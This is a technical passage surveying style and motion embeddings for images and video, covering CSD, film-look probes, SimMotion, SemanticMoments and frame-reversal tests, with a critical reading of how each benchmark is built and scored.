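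A Gram matrix discards an image's layout but can still carry information about the objects in it. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name objects from the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer. The right label was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Texture can be enough to identify an object, as stripes suggest a tiger however its body parts are arranged. Two Gram matrices could therefore match because both images show tigers, rather than because the images share a style. The risk is smaller in the early layers, where the classifier did much worse.

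### Contrastive Style Descriptors

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder specifically for style, unlike VGG-19, which had no such training. Their Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) are now a common way to score style.

For training pairs, they searched the captions of 12 million web images for the names of artists, artistic media and movements. After they removed duplicates, 511,921 images and 3,840 tags remained. Two images count as a pair if they share at least one tag, so a garden by Monet and a harbour by Monet should get similar embeddings. Let $s_{i,j}$ be the cosine between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$, and let $\hat{s}_{i,j}$ be 1 if they share a tag and 0 if they don't. The loss for the pair is

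$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = -\hat{s}_{i,j}\,\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq j}\exp(s_{i,k}/\tau)}.$$

Training lowers this loss by raising image $i$'s cosine similarity with images that share a tag with it, relative to its similarity with the rest of the batch. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.1, gives the most weight to the most similar of those other images.

An additional loss term, which needs no tags, pulls together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. This teaches the encoder to ignore whatever the alterations change. Encoders meant for recognising objects usually learn from copies with altered colours and added blur. CSD's training only flips, rotates and resizes the images, so that the encoder does not learn to ignore colour and blur. DisMo, by contrast, altered colours to keep appearance out of a motion embedding.

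Somepalli and colleagues tested CSD on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 works by 1,119 artists, by checking whether each painting's nearest neighbour was by the same artist. This was true for 64.56% of paintings, compared with 0.09% expected by chance. CLIP, which supplied CSD's starting weights, reached 59.4%, so most of this ability comes from ordinary caption training. Gram matrices reached only 25.9%, but the test put them at a disadvantage by using VGG's last layer, where object information is strongest.

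Painters often return to the same subjects, such as water lilies, so an encoder can raise its score on WikiArt by matching subject instead of style. Somepalli and colleagues also tested encoders on DomainNet, which has pictures of the same kinds of object in different media, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They used one group of object classes for the queries and another for the database, which reduces this problem. The nearest neighbour was in the same medium as the query 78.3% of the time with CSD and 74.0% with CLIP, where chance is 20%. CSD can therefore match style across different subjects, though its advantage over CLIP is again modest.

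### How much content a style embedding keeps

Content still affects the matches when the database contains the same kinds of object as the query. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) reports that on DomainNet, CSD's top match shared the query's medium 88.47% of the time and its object class 57.68% of the time, compared with 86.64% and 64.42% for CLIP. Style training reduced the influence of content, but a search with a sketch of a dog would still often return another sketch of a dog.

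Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, examined what this means for individual artists. For each artist $k$ he calculated

$$g_k = w_k - c_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the median CSD cosine between two of the artist's own works and $c_k$ is the median cosine between the artist's works and those of the most similar other artist. If $g_k$ is negative, somebody else's paintings are typically closer to the artist's work than the artist's own paintings are to one another. This happened for 20 of 89 artists. Most of these artists had fewer than 25 works in the test, and only three of the 20 gaps were clearly below zero on their own, so the overall rate is more reliable than any one name on the list.

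One of the 20 was the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan. His paintings have a median cosine of 0.289 with one another and 0.319 with those of Ivan Shishkin. Both men painted birch and pine forests with low horizons, but Levitan's handling is looser and his colour softer, while Shishkin painted with botanical precision. The score reflects what they share, including their subject. Two painters of one school can look alike to a person too, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but a high score for "Levitan" may not be evidence of Levitan's style in particular.

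Frochte also tried removing differences in subject by using only the WikiArt artists' portraits. The number of artists with negative gaps rose from 10 to 17 out of 99. Artists were harder to tell apart when they all painted the same kind of subject, so the CSD embedding separates them partly by what they chose to paint, not just by how they painted.

Some of the failures have a simpler cause. Goya's works are so close to each other and to many other artists' works in the embedding that he was the nearest rival of seven painters. Frochte corrected for this by subtracting each image's average similarity to its nearest neighbours. When he scored works against an artist's whole collection, the correction cut the number of negative gaps from 12 to 4. Painters of the same tradition still overlapped, as they also did with CLIP, DINOv2 and another image encoder, SigLIP.

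Better training pairs might reduce the overlap. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MegaStyle* that an artist's name is too coarse a label, since even van Gogh's paintings from a single period can differ noticeably in style. They combined 170,000 written descriptions of styles with 400,000 descriptions of content and used an image generator to produce 1.4 million pictures. Pictures made from the same style description count as pairs, whatever they show. Because the combinations are random, a picture's subject should no longer predict its style label, as it does for Levitan. The drawback is that "style" is now defined by how one generator renders a description. If that generator adds kimonos whenever it draws a woodblock print, the subject will again predict the style label.

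### Naming a film from a single frame

Feature films are a harder case than paintings because a film's look comes partly from the set and partly from colour grading, in which a colourist gives every shot a consistent palette, contrast and texture. In *Film Look Transfer*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) built AnswerPrint, a system that applies the look of a film to a new photograph. They needed a way to score the results, so they computed CSD embeddings of frames from 30 films, with the encoder frozen, and trained a linear probe to identify which film each frame came from. They trained the probe on three quarters of the frames, and its accuracy on the rest was 0.987, against a chance level of 0.033.

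The probe may have relied on content rather than style. The data was split by frame, so the probe was trained on other frames of every film it was tested on, possibly from the same scene. Frames from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* share a hotel, a cast and costumes as well as a palette, so a probe could do as well by recognising the lobby as by recognising the colour grading.

The choice of films probably also raised the 0.987 figure, because the probe used the same CSD embedding that had selected them. Song and colleagues started with 38 candidates and kept the 30 that were most distinct in that embedding. They dropped *Spirited Away* and *Howl's Moving Castle*, whose average embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.926, and *Schindler's List*, which was too close to *Citizen Kane*. That selection is reasonable for a benchmark of distinctive looks, but the figure would probably be lower for films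 picked at random.

The probe's results on the edited photographs are better evidence. The originals were ordinary pictures containing none of the film's sets or actors. After AnswerPrint applied a film's look, the probe identified the intended film for 60.7% of the pictures, compared with at most 18.7% for methods that only transferred colour. So the probe does respond to a film's look without its sets or actors, and apparently to more than its colours.

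The transfer is imperfect, so we can't read 60.7% as the share of the original accuracy due to style. A high score on edited pictures also doesn't guarantee a clean transfer. InjectFusion, a competing method, scored 58.7% but sometimes replaced parts of the photograph with objects and rooms from the film. In a blind comparison by eight film practitioners, the probe's choice matched the output that most of them preferred for its look in only 65% of the trials, partly because they rejected pictures that the transfer had damaged.

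### Leaving out the source video

A test by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) addresses the objection about sets and actors more directly. Their project, LociArt, restyles part of a video, such as by turning a dog into claymation while leaving the room unchanged. To score the results, they built a reference bank from whole videos that generators had redrawn in 18 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and low-poly 3D. They embedded every frame with CSD, grouped the frames of each style into three or five clusters, and used the 80 cluster centres as prototypes.

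A frame's score for style $s$ is its cosine with the closest of that style's prototypes, $\mathcal{P}_s$. The video's score, Style Prototype Similarity, is the average over its $N$ frames:

$$\mathrm{SPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \max_{v\in\mathcal{P}_s}\cos(\psi_n, v),$$

where $\psi_n$ is the CSD embedding of the edited region in frame $n$.

To check that the prototypes represent style, Chen and colleagues used leave-one-source-out validation:

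1. Choose one source video and remove every sample made from it, in every style.
2. Build the prototypes again from the remaining videos.
3. Give each frame of the removed samples the style of its nearest prototype, and let the frames of each video vote.
4. Repeat with the next source video.

The votes were right 93.61% of the time, averaged over the 18 styles, where guessing would give 5.6%.

When a pencil-sketch version of a bear gets the right label in the LociArt test, it has matched sketches of other subjects, because no version of that bear is left in the bank. The probe on film frames couldn't have this safeguard, because the film is both the source and the label. Removing every frame of *Dune* would leave no frames with the right label to match. The nearest equivalents would be to hold out whole scenes, or to label films by colourist and hold out one film at a time. The LociArt test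 is also closer to what a search does, because it compares frames with prototypes by cosine similarity, without training a classifier.

The test is easier in other ways, since LEGO and watercolour differ far more than the colour grades of two science-fiction films. The samples also came from only two generators, and CSD may partly be detecting how those generators draw a given style. The result is good evidence that CSD can separate broad kinds of rendering regardless of subject, but it doesn't show whether CSD can do the same for two colour grades.

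Raw SPS values also need careful interpretation. The best system in LociArt scores 0.705 when it restyles backgrounds but only 0.407 when it restyles foreground objects, although a separate AI judge rated its stylization highly overall. The prototypes come from full frames, so a tightly cropped object may resemble them less, even when it has been restyled well.

### What an average over frames can't see

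SPS averages separately encoded frames, so it ignores their order. Style scores computed this way cannot measure cutting rhythm, the order of shots or the direction of a pan, which are all part of a film's style.

Suppose an editor has four shots, each four seconds long. One version plays them one after another, and the other cuts between them every second until all the footage is used. The two versions would look very different to a viewer, but they contain the same frames, so they match perfectly on every frame-averaged score. *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video* (2026) found that shots last 1.2 seconds on average in cinematic advertisements on social media and about four seconds in modern films.

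Some editing leaves traces in single frames. A dissolve overlaps two shots in the same picture, and a very fast pan blurs the whole frame. A plain cut leaves no trace in any single frame, so an encoder can only detect it by comparing frames. *Autoregressive Modeling of Film with Applications in Video Montage* (2026) marks cuts explicitly. It turns each frame of an edited film into tokens and inserts a special token at every cut, so the sequence records how long each shot lasts. Its model uses these sequences to assemble new edits. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would help to find films with a similar editing rhythm.

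### Transitions

In *V-Trans4Style*, Guhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn style from the transitions between shots, such as fades, dissolves and pull-ins. They had annotators sort 1,379 online videos into five production styles: vlogs, influencer videos, nature or city scenes, photo slideshows and anime. A network then learned to predict both the type of transition and the style of the whole video from only the few frames in which the transition takes place. They used its internal vectors to derive one embedding for each of 30 transition types and one for each style.

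The system uses these embeddings to recommend transitions for a new video. It first predicts a sequence that suits the footage, then adjusts it to increase the cosine similarity between the average embedding of its transitions and the embedding of the desired style. The table gives this similarity, averaged over 100 test videos.

| Desired style | Before adjustment | After gradient adjustment | After a further search |
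|---|---|---|---|
| Vlog | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.188 |
| Influencer | −0.022 | 0.010 | 0.227 |
| Nature or city | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.356 |
| Photo slideshow | −0.018 | 0.021 | 0.729 |
| Anime | −0.035 | 0.019 | −0.001 |

Most of the improvement comes from the last step, which tries similar transitions and keeps those that bring the average closest to the style embedding. The table reports the same cosine similarity that this step maximises, so the increase shows that the search works but not that viewers would recognise the style. Anime didn't benefit, possibly because it had only 15 labelled videos.

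A more basic problem with the style embeddings, which Guhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the five categories differ in content as well as in transitions. The network's input includes the frames themselves, and a drawn face halfway through a dissolve is enough to identify anime. To test whether the transitions themselves carry style, one could train the network on only their types and timing, or apply the same transitions to footage from every category. V-Trans4Style uses the right part of the video but doesn't separate its style from its content. It also leaves cuts and camera movement to future work.

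### Camera movement

Work on camera movement has gone further in removing content. Zhang and Ping (2026), in *Did You Steal My Shot?*, built a detector for generated videos that copy the camera work of existing ones. They argue that encoders trained on ordinary footage learn to predict camera movement from the scene, because drone shots, for example, tend to show landscapes. So they trained their detector on 20,000 synthetic clips of plain spheres and flat surfaces, in which only the camera moves. The clips cover 11 kinds of camera work, including crane shots and the dolly zoom.

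The encoder receives optical flow instead of pixels, along with a quantity borrowed from fluid dynamics called vorticity. If $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical parts of the flow, the vorticity is

$$\zeta = \frac{\partial v}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial y}.$$

When a camera rolls at angular speed $\omega$ about the point $(c_x, c_y)$, the flow is $u = -\omega(y-c_y)$ and $v = \omega(x-c_x)$. The flow is zero at the centre of the roll and grows towards the edges, so different parts of the picture seem to be moving differently. The vorticity is $2\omega$ across the whole frame, so it represents the roll as a single uniform motion. Vorticity is less useful when the camera moves forward, because the flow then spreads outward from a point and has zero vorticity if it grows in proportion to distance from that point. The encoder therefore also receives the flow itself.

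Contrastive training teaches an encoder to place clips with similar camera movement close together. Zhang and Ping report that their detector was 3.02 times as good as the strongest existing method at finding copied camera work. Real footage is more complicated than the training clips because people and cars also move, which adds their own optical flow to the camera's.

*TriMotion* (2026) controls for content in its test. It embeds camera movement from several kinds of input, including text, and checks whether two descriptions of the same camera path match. The wrong answers are other camera paths through the same scene, so an encoder can't succeed by recognising the scene. Leave-one-source-out validation prevents the same shortcut by removing familiar content from the references.

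Even a perfect camera embedding would carry some information about content. *Seeing without Pixels* (2025) trains an encoder to match a camera's path, without any images, to a text description of the clip. This depends on camera movement being related to what is happening, as when someone wearing a camera turns to follow a ball. Two clips could therefore match in camera movement because they show the same activity.

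A single embedding may also be too coarse for a whole shot. *CamChoreo* (2026), a benchmark in which experts marked when each camera movement begins and ends, found that movements often change and overlap within a shot. An encoder that averages its camera features over the shot can lose the difference between a pan followed by a push-in and a push-in followed by a pan, just as averaging over frames loses the cuts.

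## Tests on clips altered in one respect

Two ordinary clips usually share several properties, which makes a match between them hard to interpret. Researchers can separate the properties by altering a clip in only one respect and checking what the altered clip matches.

| Alteration | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the clip in another style | Visual style | Motion and most of the content |
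| Replace the moving subject | Part of the content | Motion, setting and style |
| Repeat one frame | All motion disappears | Style and content of that frame |
| Shuffle the frames | Order, and with it most of the motion | Every individual frame |
| Play the clip backwards | Direction of the motion | Every individual frame, and how much neighbouring frames differ |

The clearest tests add a second clip and check which of the two ranks higher. In the three-axis example, we compared a sketch of the walking dog with a film of the dog jumping, and their order depended on the weights we chose. With a real encoder, the ranking is evidence of what the weights are.

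### Taking the motion away

The early tests examined classifiers rather than matches. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much C3D, a network that names the action in a 16-frame clip, depends on motion. Replacing each clip with one of its frames repeated 16 times cut C3D's accuracy from 79% to 54% on UCF101, a collection with 101 action classes, and by about 15 points on Kinetics.

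But the frozen clip differs from the original in more than its motion. C3D was trained on moving video, so it may do worse on a still clip simply because such clips are unfamiliar. The chosen frame may also miss the moment that identifies the action. To correct for the first problem, Huang and colleagues trained a second network to generate a plausible 16-frame clip from a single frame, without any information about the real motion. To correct for the second, they tried several frames from each clip and kept the one that C3D classified most confidently. With these corrections, the drop in accuracy shrank to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics. It was less than one point for about 40% of the UCF101 classes and 35% of the Kinetics classes. C3D could recognise dog walking without the clip's real motion, but still needed it for push-ups and juggling.

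The corrected figures may be a little too low. Picking whichever of several frames the model is most confident about could raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to motion, and the original clip did not have this advantage. Still, most of the original 25-point loss evidently came from the strangeness of the frozen clip and the choice of frame. Tests that shuffle frames have the same problem, because shuffled clips are also unlike anything in ordinary footage.

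### Restyling compared with shuffling

Kowal and colleagues compared two alterations directly, and they did it on the network's internal numbers, so their measure doesn't depend on whether the network names the action correctly. One kind of pair shows the same clip in two different painted styles. The other keeps the style and shuffles the frames. For each channel of a layer, averaged over the clip, they calculated how strongly its values on the two members of a pair correlate across many pairs. If $S_{\text{static}}$ is the average correlation for shuffled pairs and $S_{\text{dynamic}}$ the average for restyled pairs, the share of the layer that they assign to factor $F$ is

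$$\text{share}_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}.$$

The last term pairs each clip with itself, so $S_{\text{identical}}$ is always 1.

The last layer of SlowOnly, a convolutional network trained on Kinetics, measured 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic. These shares understate the difference because the formula compresses the correlations into a narrow range. Inverting the formula gives a correlation of about 0.95 for the shuffled pairs and 0.37 for the restyled ones. Shuffling the frames hardly changed the layer's output, while new colours and textures changed it a great deal.

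The table gives correlations calculated this way for two networks and three training sets. FastOnly reads frames at a higher rate than SlowOnly.

| Training data | SlowOnly, shuffled | SlowOnly, restyled | FastOnly, shuffled | FastOnly, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Something-Something V2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

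FastOnly trained on Something-Something V2 is the only network that clearly depends more on frame order than on style. SlowOnly trained on Diving48 is heavily biased towards static information. This was a surprise, because the dataset's creators meant it to be free of static shortcuts. All its classes are dives, and some differ by a single flip or rotation. As a check, Kowal and colleagues trained the networks on shuffled frames, and accuracy fell most on Something-Something V2.

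The word "dynamic" is imprecise here because a restyled clip keeps its objects as well as its motion. A channel that responds to the outline of a dog will therefore also correlate across the two styles. SlowOnly's 0.37 may partly reflect content, so motion may contribute less than that. A test has to change content and motion independently to separate their effects.

### SimMotion

Huberman and colleagues built the SimMotion benchmark in February 2026. Its synthetic half has 250 triplets, or 750 videos. Each triplet contains a query clip, a clip with the same motion but one altered property, and a third clip that looks like the query but moves differently.

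1. A language model writes a description of the scene, a change to make to it, a motion and a different motion.
2. An image generator draws the original scene and the changed scene.
3. A video generator, WAN 2.2, animates the two pictures together from the same description of the motion, so that the resulting clips move in step.
4. The video generator animates the original picture again with the different motion. This is the rival, and it starts from the same picture as the query.

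The triplets fall into five categories of 50, according to what changes: a static object in the scene, the moving subject's clothing or other attributes, the subject itself, the camera's viewpoint, or the rendering. An encoder succeeds if it gives the same-motion clip a higher cosine similarity than every other candidate. The candidates include the rival and the benchmark's other videos, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

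The second half uses real footage and has 40 queries, each with 1,000 candidates and one right answer. To find the right answers, Huberman and colleagues searched a stock-footage site for clips that matched a description of each query's motion, and human annotators judged which clip moved most like the query. One wrong candidate is another part of the query's source video, with different motion. Most of the other candidates are random clips from Kinetics.

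The table gives the percentage of queries for which each encoder ranked the right clip first. The last two rows are for SemanticMoments, the paper's own method.

| Encoder | Static object | Clothing | Subject | Viewpoint | Rendering | Real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP4Clip | 48 | 64 | 18 | 62 | 20 | 10.0 |
| DINOv2 | 30 | 88 | 18 | 62 | 24 | 12.5 |
| VideoPrism | 64 | 90 | 28 | 68 | 22 | 12.5 |
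| VideoMoCo | 78 | 84 | 82 | 46 | 32 | 12.5 |
| VideoMAE | 90 | 98 | 64 | 78 | 66 | 17.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 92 | 98 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 27.5 |
| CoCLR | 76 | 82 | 52 | 40 | 26 | 5.0 |
| I3D | 98 | 96 | 74 | 74 | 80 | 27.5 |
| SemanticMoments on DINOv2 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 42.5 |
| SemanticMoments on V-JEPA 2 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 72 | 27.5 |

### When only the rendering changes

In the rendering category, both the right clip and its rival have the same content as the query, so content doesn't help in choosing between them. The right clip has the query's motion but a different style, and the rival has the query's style but different motion.

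DINOv2, which encodes each frame separately, succeeds in 12 of 50 cases (24%). That is far better than a random pick, so its embeddings do reflect, to some extent, that a photographed scene and a painted one show the same thing. The paper doesn't say what ranked first in the other 38 cases, but it was probably the rival, because it begins with the same picture as the query. If so, DINOv2's matches usually depend more on shared style than on the traces movement leaves in single frames, such as the positions of the limbs.

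V-JEPA 2 scores 46%. Motion clearly affects its embeddings more, but it still fails slightly more than half the time when the rendering changes. So a V-JEPA 2 match between two clips that look alike isn't good evidence that they move alike.

I3D, a network from 2017, scores 80%. It has one branch for ordinary frames and one for optical flow. Flow discards colour and texture, and the two clips move in step, so their flow should be nearly the same. But a flow branch doesn't guarantee a high score, since CoCLR also has both branches and scores only 26%.

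### When the moving subject changes

In this test, all the clips share the same style, and the model must match the query clip by motion rather than content. The correct clip shows a different subject making the same movement as in the query clip, in the same setting, while the incorrect clip shows the original subject doing something else.

CLIP4Clip, which combines CLIP's frame embeddings, succeeds in 18% of cases. Its matches usually depend more on who or what is in the clip than on how it moves. V-JEPA 2 succeeds in 72% of cases, so it usually matches clips by motion even when the subject is new.

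V-JEPA 2 thus failed to find the same motion in 28% of cases after a change of subject and 54% after a change of rendering. These results suggest that it can match motion across subjects and is less reliable across renderings. They do not establish that style weighs more than content in its embedding, because the two changes are not the same size. Redrawing a clip alters every part of every frame, including the background, which stays intact when only the subject is replaced.

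VideoMoCo, trained by contrastive learning on unlabelled video, scores even more unevenly, with 82% for a new subject and 32% for a new rendering. The 82% is the best result in its category, though it beats SemanticMoments on V-JEPA 2 by only one clip out of 50. Huberman and colleagues nevertheless write that all the existing encoders get worse when the subject changes. VideoMoCo's two scores show that an encoder can largely ignore the subject and still depend heavily on the rendering, so a single figure for "appearance bias" would hide this difference.

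### SemanticMoments

SemanticMoments tries to recover motion from an existing encoder without any further training. Average pooling keeps only the mean of each feature over time, and the method adds two statistics of how the feature varies around that mean. As before, $f_{t,p}$ is the vector for patch $p$ at time $t$. For each patch, the method calculates

$$\mu_p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{t,p}, \qquad \mu_p^{(k)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_{t,p}-\mu_p\right)^k \quad \text{for } k = 2, 3,$$

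where the powers apply to each number in the vector separately. With $k=2$ this is the variance, which is large when a feature changes a lot during the clip. With $k=3$ it is the third central moment, which is positive when a feature is usually a little below its mean and occasionally far above it, and negative in the opposite case.

The method then averages each statistic over all the patches, which gives three vectors, $M^{(1)}$, $M^{(2)}$ and $M^{(3)}$. The first is the ordinary pooled embedding. The final descriptor joins them end to end with fixed weights:

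$$\phi = \left[\,\alpha_1 M^{(1)};\ \alpha_2 M^{(2)};\ \alpha_3 M^{(3)}\,\right], \qquad (\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3) = (1, 8, 4).$$

For example, a single feature of one patch could have the values 0, 0, 0, 4 over four frames in one clip and 2, 2, 2, −2 in another.

| | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 2, 2, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Differences from the mean | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 1, 1, 1, −3 |
| Variance | (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3 |
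| Third moment | (−1 − 1 − 1 + 27) / 4 = 6 | (1 + 1 + 1 − 27) / 4 = −6 |

Both clips have the same mean and variance, so descriptors made of only those two values would have a cosine of 1. The third moment distinguishes a brief rise from a brief dip by its sign. With the weights above, the two descriptors are (1, 24, 24) and (1, 24, −24), and their cosine is 1/1153, or almost zero.

On the synthetic triplets, DINOv2's score rises from 24% to 78% where the rendering changes and from 18% to 78% where the subject changes. A new rendering shifts the average look of every patch but apparently has much less effect on how the patches vary, and the weights give most of the influence to that pattern of variation.

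### Seventeen of forty

The main result on real video is 42.5% (17 of 40 queries), again with DINOv2, compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for the best existing encoders. With so few queries, a score of 17 is compatible with a true success rate of about 29% to 58%.

Huberman and colleagues also compared different moment weights on those same 40 queries.

| Weights for mean, variance, third moment | Queries right, of 40 |
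|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 5 |
| 1, 8, 0 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| 1, 8, 4 | 17 |

The researchers also used the 40 queries to compare numbers of frames, and adopted 32, which did best. When researchers compare several settings and report the best one's score on the same queries, some of its advantage is likely to be luck. With equal weights, which need no tuning, the method gets 12 queries right, only one more than either V-JEPA 2 or I3D. A fair test would fix the weights before collecting new queries.

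Two parts of the result look more reliable. Adding the third moment raises the score at both settings where the table allows a comparison, from 5 queries to 12 and from 6 to 17. The method also more than doubles the score of DINOv2 alone, even with equal weights. It doesn't improve V-JEPA 2's score on real clips, which stays at 11.

Results on Jester, the hand-gesture dataset, don't depend on the 40 queries. Huberman and colleagues labelled each gesture clip by a majority vote of its 20 nearest neighbours. SemanticMoments raised the accuracy of DINOv2 from 8.5% to 25.7% and that of V-JEPA 2 from 12.5% to 28.6%, while I3D scored 26.8% without it. The moments therefore add information about motion to these embeddings, but their accuracy is only about the same as I3D's.

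### Why the descriptor can't tell opening from closing

Average pooling ignores frame order when the encoder handles each frame separately, as DINOv2 does, and the higher moments don't change that. Suppose we put the frames in a new order $\pi$, so that frame $\pi(t)$ now appears at time $t$. The mean of each patch stays the same, and

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_{\pi(t),p}-\mu_p\right)^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_{t,p}-\mu_p\right)^k,$$

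because both sides add up the same terms in a different order. Averaging over patches can't bring the order back, so the whole descriptor is unchanged. The sequences 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, 0, 0, 0 both have mean 1, variance 3 and third moment 6. A clip of a door opening and the same clip played backwards therefore have a cosine of exactly 1, and no choice of weights changes this. Adding fourth or fifth moments wouldn't help either.

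The paper says the third moment captures the "polarity" of motion, a term that could mislead. The third moment shows whether a feature's unusual values are high or low, not whether they come early or late. In one of the paper's examples, SemanticMoments matches two clips of doors opening. It would score the second clip just as highly if that clip were played in reverse.

The proof doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE, whose patch vectors can change with the order of the frames. Another way to make matches sensitive to direction is to take moments of the differences between successive frames, $f_{t+1,p}-f_{t,p}$. Playing a clip backwards reverses the sign of every difference, and therefore of their mean and third moment. Huberman and colleagues tried a version based on differences, which got only 9 of the 40 real queries right. Sensitivity to direction may have little value on a benchmark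 with few competing clips that differ only in direction.

In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when frame order is ignored. They collected pairs of opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding, from three datasets and trained a linear classifier to separate each pair. With the average of CLIP's frame embeddings, the classifier was right 53.5% of the time on the pairs from Something-Something V2, where guessing gives 50%. With the same embeddings joined end to end in order, it was right 71.6% of the time, so the frames contained information that averaging had mostly removed. The average did better on kitchen videos, at 63.4%. Real openings and closings are separate recordings, not reversals of each other, and their frames can differ in ways that reveal the action.

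Joining 16 frames produces a vector of 8,192 numbers, which is clumsy for a large search. Bagad and Zisserman therefore trained a small network to summarise the sequence of DINOv2 frame embeddings as a straight line in a new space:

$$z_t = z_s + \frac{t}{T}\,z_d.$$

The vector $z_s$ is where the line starts, and $z_d$ is its direction. Reversing a clip should roughly reverse $z_d$, even though each moment in the clip stays the same. The two vectors together have 768 numbers, and a classifier using them reached 86.6% on the same pairs. The line was weak on sideways movement, at 75.2% compared with 96.1% for V-JEPA, possibly because it uses only one summary vector per frame.

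### Reversed copies in a search

These results come from classifiers, so they don't show how much direction affects a search. Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a current embedding model built on a language model that accepts video. They used RTime, a benchmark that pairs clips with reversed copies. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) gives the example of a clip of a woman opening a laptop, which shows her closing it when played in reverse.

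Over 990 such pairs, the mean cosine between a clip and its reversed copy was 0.95. The model distinguished the captions more clearly, with embeddings of opposite captions 0.67 apart on average, compared with 0.29 for opposite clips. When Oyama and colleagues searched with captions, the right clip came first 89.5% of the time among the original clips, and 55.5% once the reversed copies were added. A model that found the right pair just as often but chose between the two directions at random would score about 45%. Direction therefore has a small influence on this model's ranking.

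Further training can increase that influence. Oyama and colleagues trained the model with two additional losses. One pushes a clip's embedding away from that of its reversed copy, and the other keeps all embeddings near their original positions. The score with reversed copies rose to 63.2%, and the average accuracy of ordinary searches across six benchmarks stayed the same.

A cosine of 0.95 would be hard to interpret without the search results, because encoders differ in how close together they place clips in general. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) removed patches from clips. At the most severe level, VideoPrism's embeddings still had a similarity above 0.98 with those of the intact clips, but a probe could name the action in only 2.7% of the damaged clips. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings changed more, but the probe was right 46.1%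 of the time. If all of an encoder's embeddings point in nearly the same direction, a drop from 1 to 0.98 can be enough to mix up a clip with its neighbours. This is a good reason to score altered clips by rank against a rival, as SimMotion does, rather than by raw cosine.

### The motion-inversion probe

Yeh and colleagues used reversal to test whether their encoder TT-VidT, which uses an anchor frame and few motion tokens, registers the direction of movement. They chose nine pairs of classes from Something-Something V2 in which a simple change to the video turns one class into the other. Three pairs swap when the picture is mirrored left to right, such as pushing something left and pushing it right. Two swap when the picture is turned upside down, and four swap when the clip runs backwards, such as moving something towards the camera and moving it away.

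The test has four steps:

1. Train an attentive probe on embeddings of unaltered clips.
2. Keep only the clips whose class the probe gets right.
3. Mirror, invert or reverse those clips and run them through the encoder again.
4. Classify the new embeddings with the same probe.

If the answer moves to the opposite class, the encoder has detected the new direction. If the answer stays the same, it was probably based on something the change didn't affect. The answer can also move to a third class. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of clips that moved to the opposite class, then the percentage that kept their original class. The last column instead gives the relative loss of accuracy when the team shuffled the order in time and retrained the probe.

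| Encoder | Mirrored left to right | Upside down | Reversed | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT-VidT | 81.2 / 0.6 | 59.5 / 0.9 | 71.4 / 1.0 | 50.9% |
| VideoMAE | 66.9 / 9.7 | 55.1 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 20.9 | 50.0% |
| DisMo | 34.5 / 35.0 | 8.4 / 43.2 | 34.5 / 16.4 | 31.9% |
| DINOv3, single frame | 37.1 / 24.5 | 11.8 / 22.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 3.1% |

The reversed column is the most informative because reversal leaves every frame unchanged, so the single-frame control never changes its answer. Mirroring is a weaker test of motion. The control follows it on 37.1% of clips, presumably because a single frame can show whether a hand is coming in from the left or the right. DisMo does no better than the control under mirroring.

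When clips are reversed, TT-VidT switches to the opposite class on 71.4% of them, keeps its answer on 1.0%, and chooses a third class on 27.6%. Of the clips it had classified correctly, VideoMAE switches to the opposite class on 38.6% and keeps its answer on 20.9%. Yeh and colleagues write that TT-VidT follows the inverted motion on nearly every clip, which overstates the 71.4% result.

Each encoder is also tested on a different set of clips, because the test keeps only those that the encoder's own probe classified correctly. If VideoMAE's set happens to include more clips that are easy to recognise from a still, that would make its figures look worse. Using only clips that every encoder's probe classified correctly would remove the problem.

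### What shuffling leaves out

Shuffling frames is the older and more common way to test whether a model uses time. *Only Time Can Tell* (2021) uses it to find actions that people and models can't recognise without temporal information, and presents yawning, sneezing and crying as a puzzle for the reader. But shuffling reduces the accuracy of TT-VidT and VideoMAE by almost the same share, 50.9% and 50.0%. On that evidence alone, the two encoders would seem equally good at using time.

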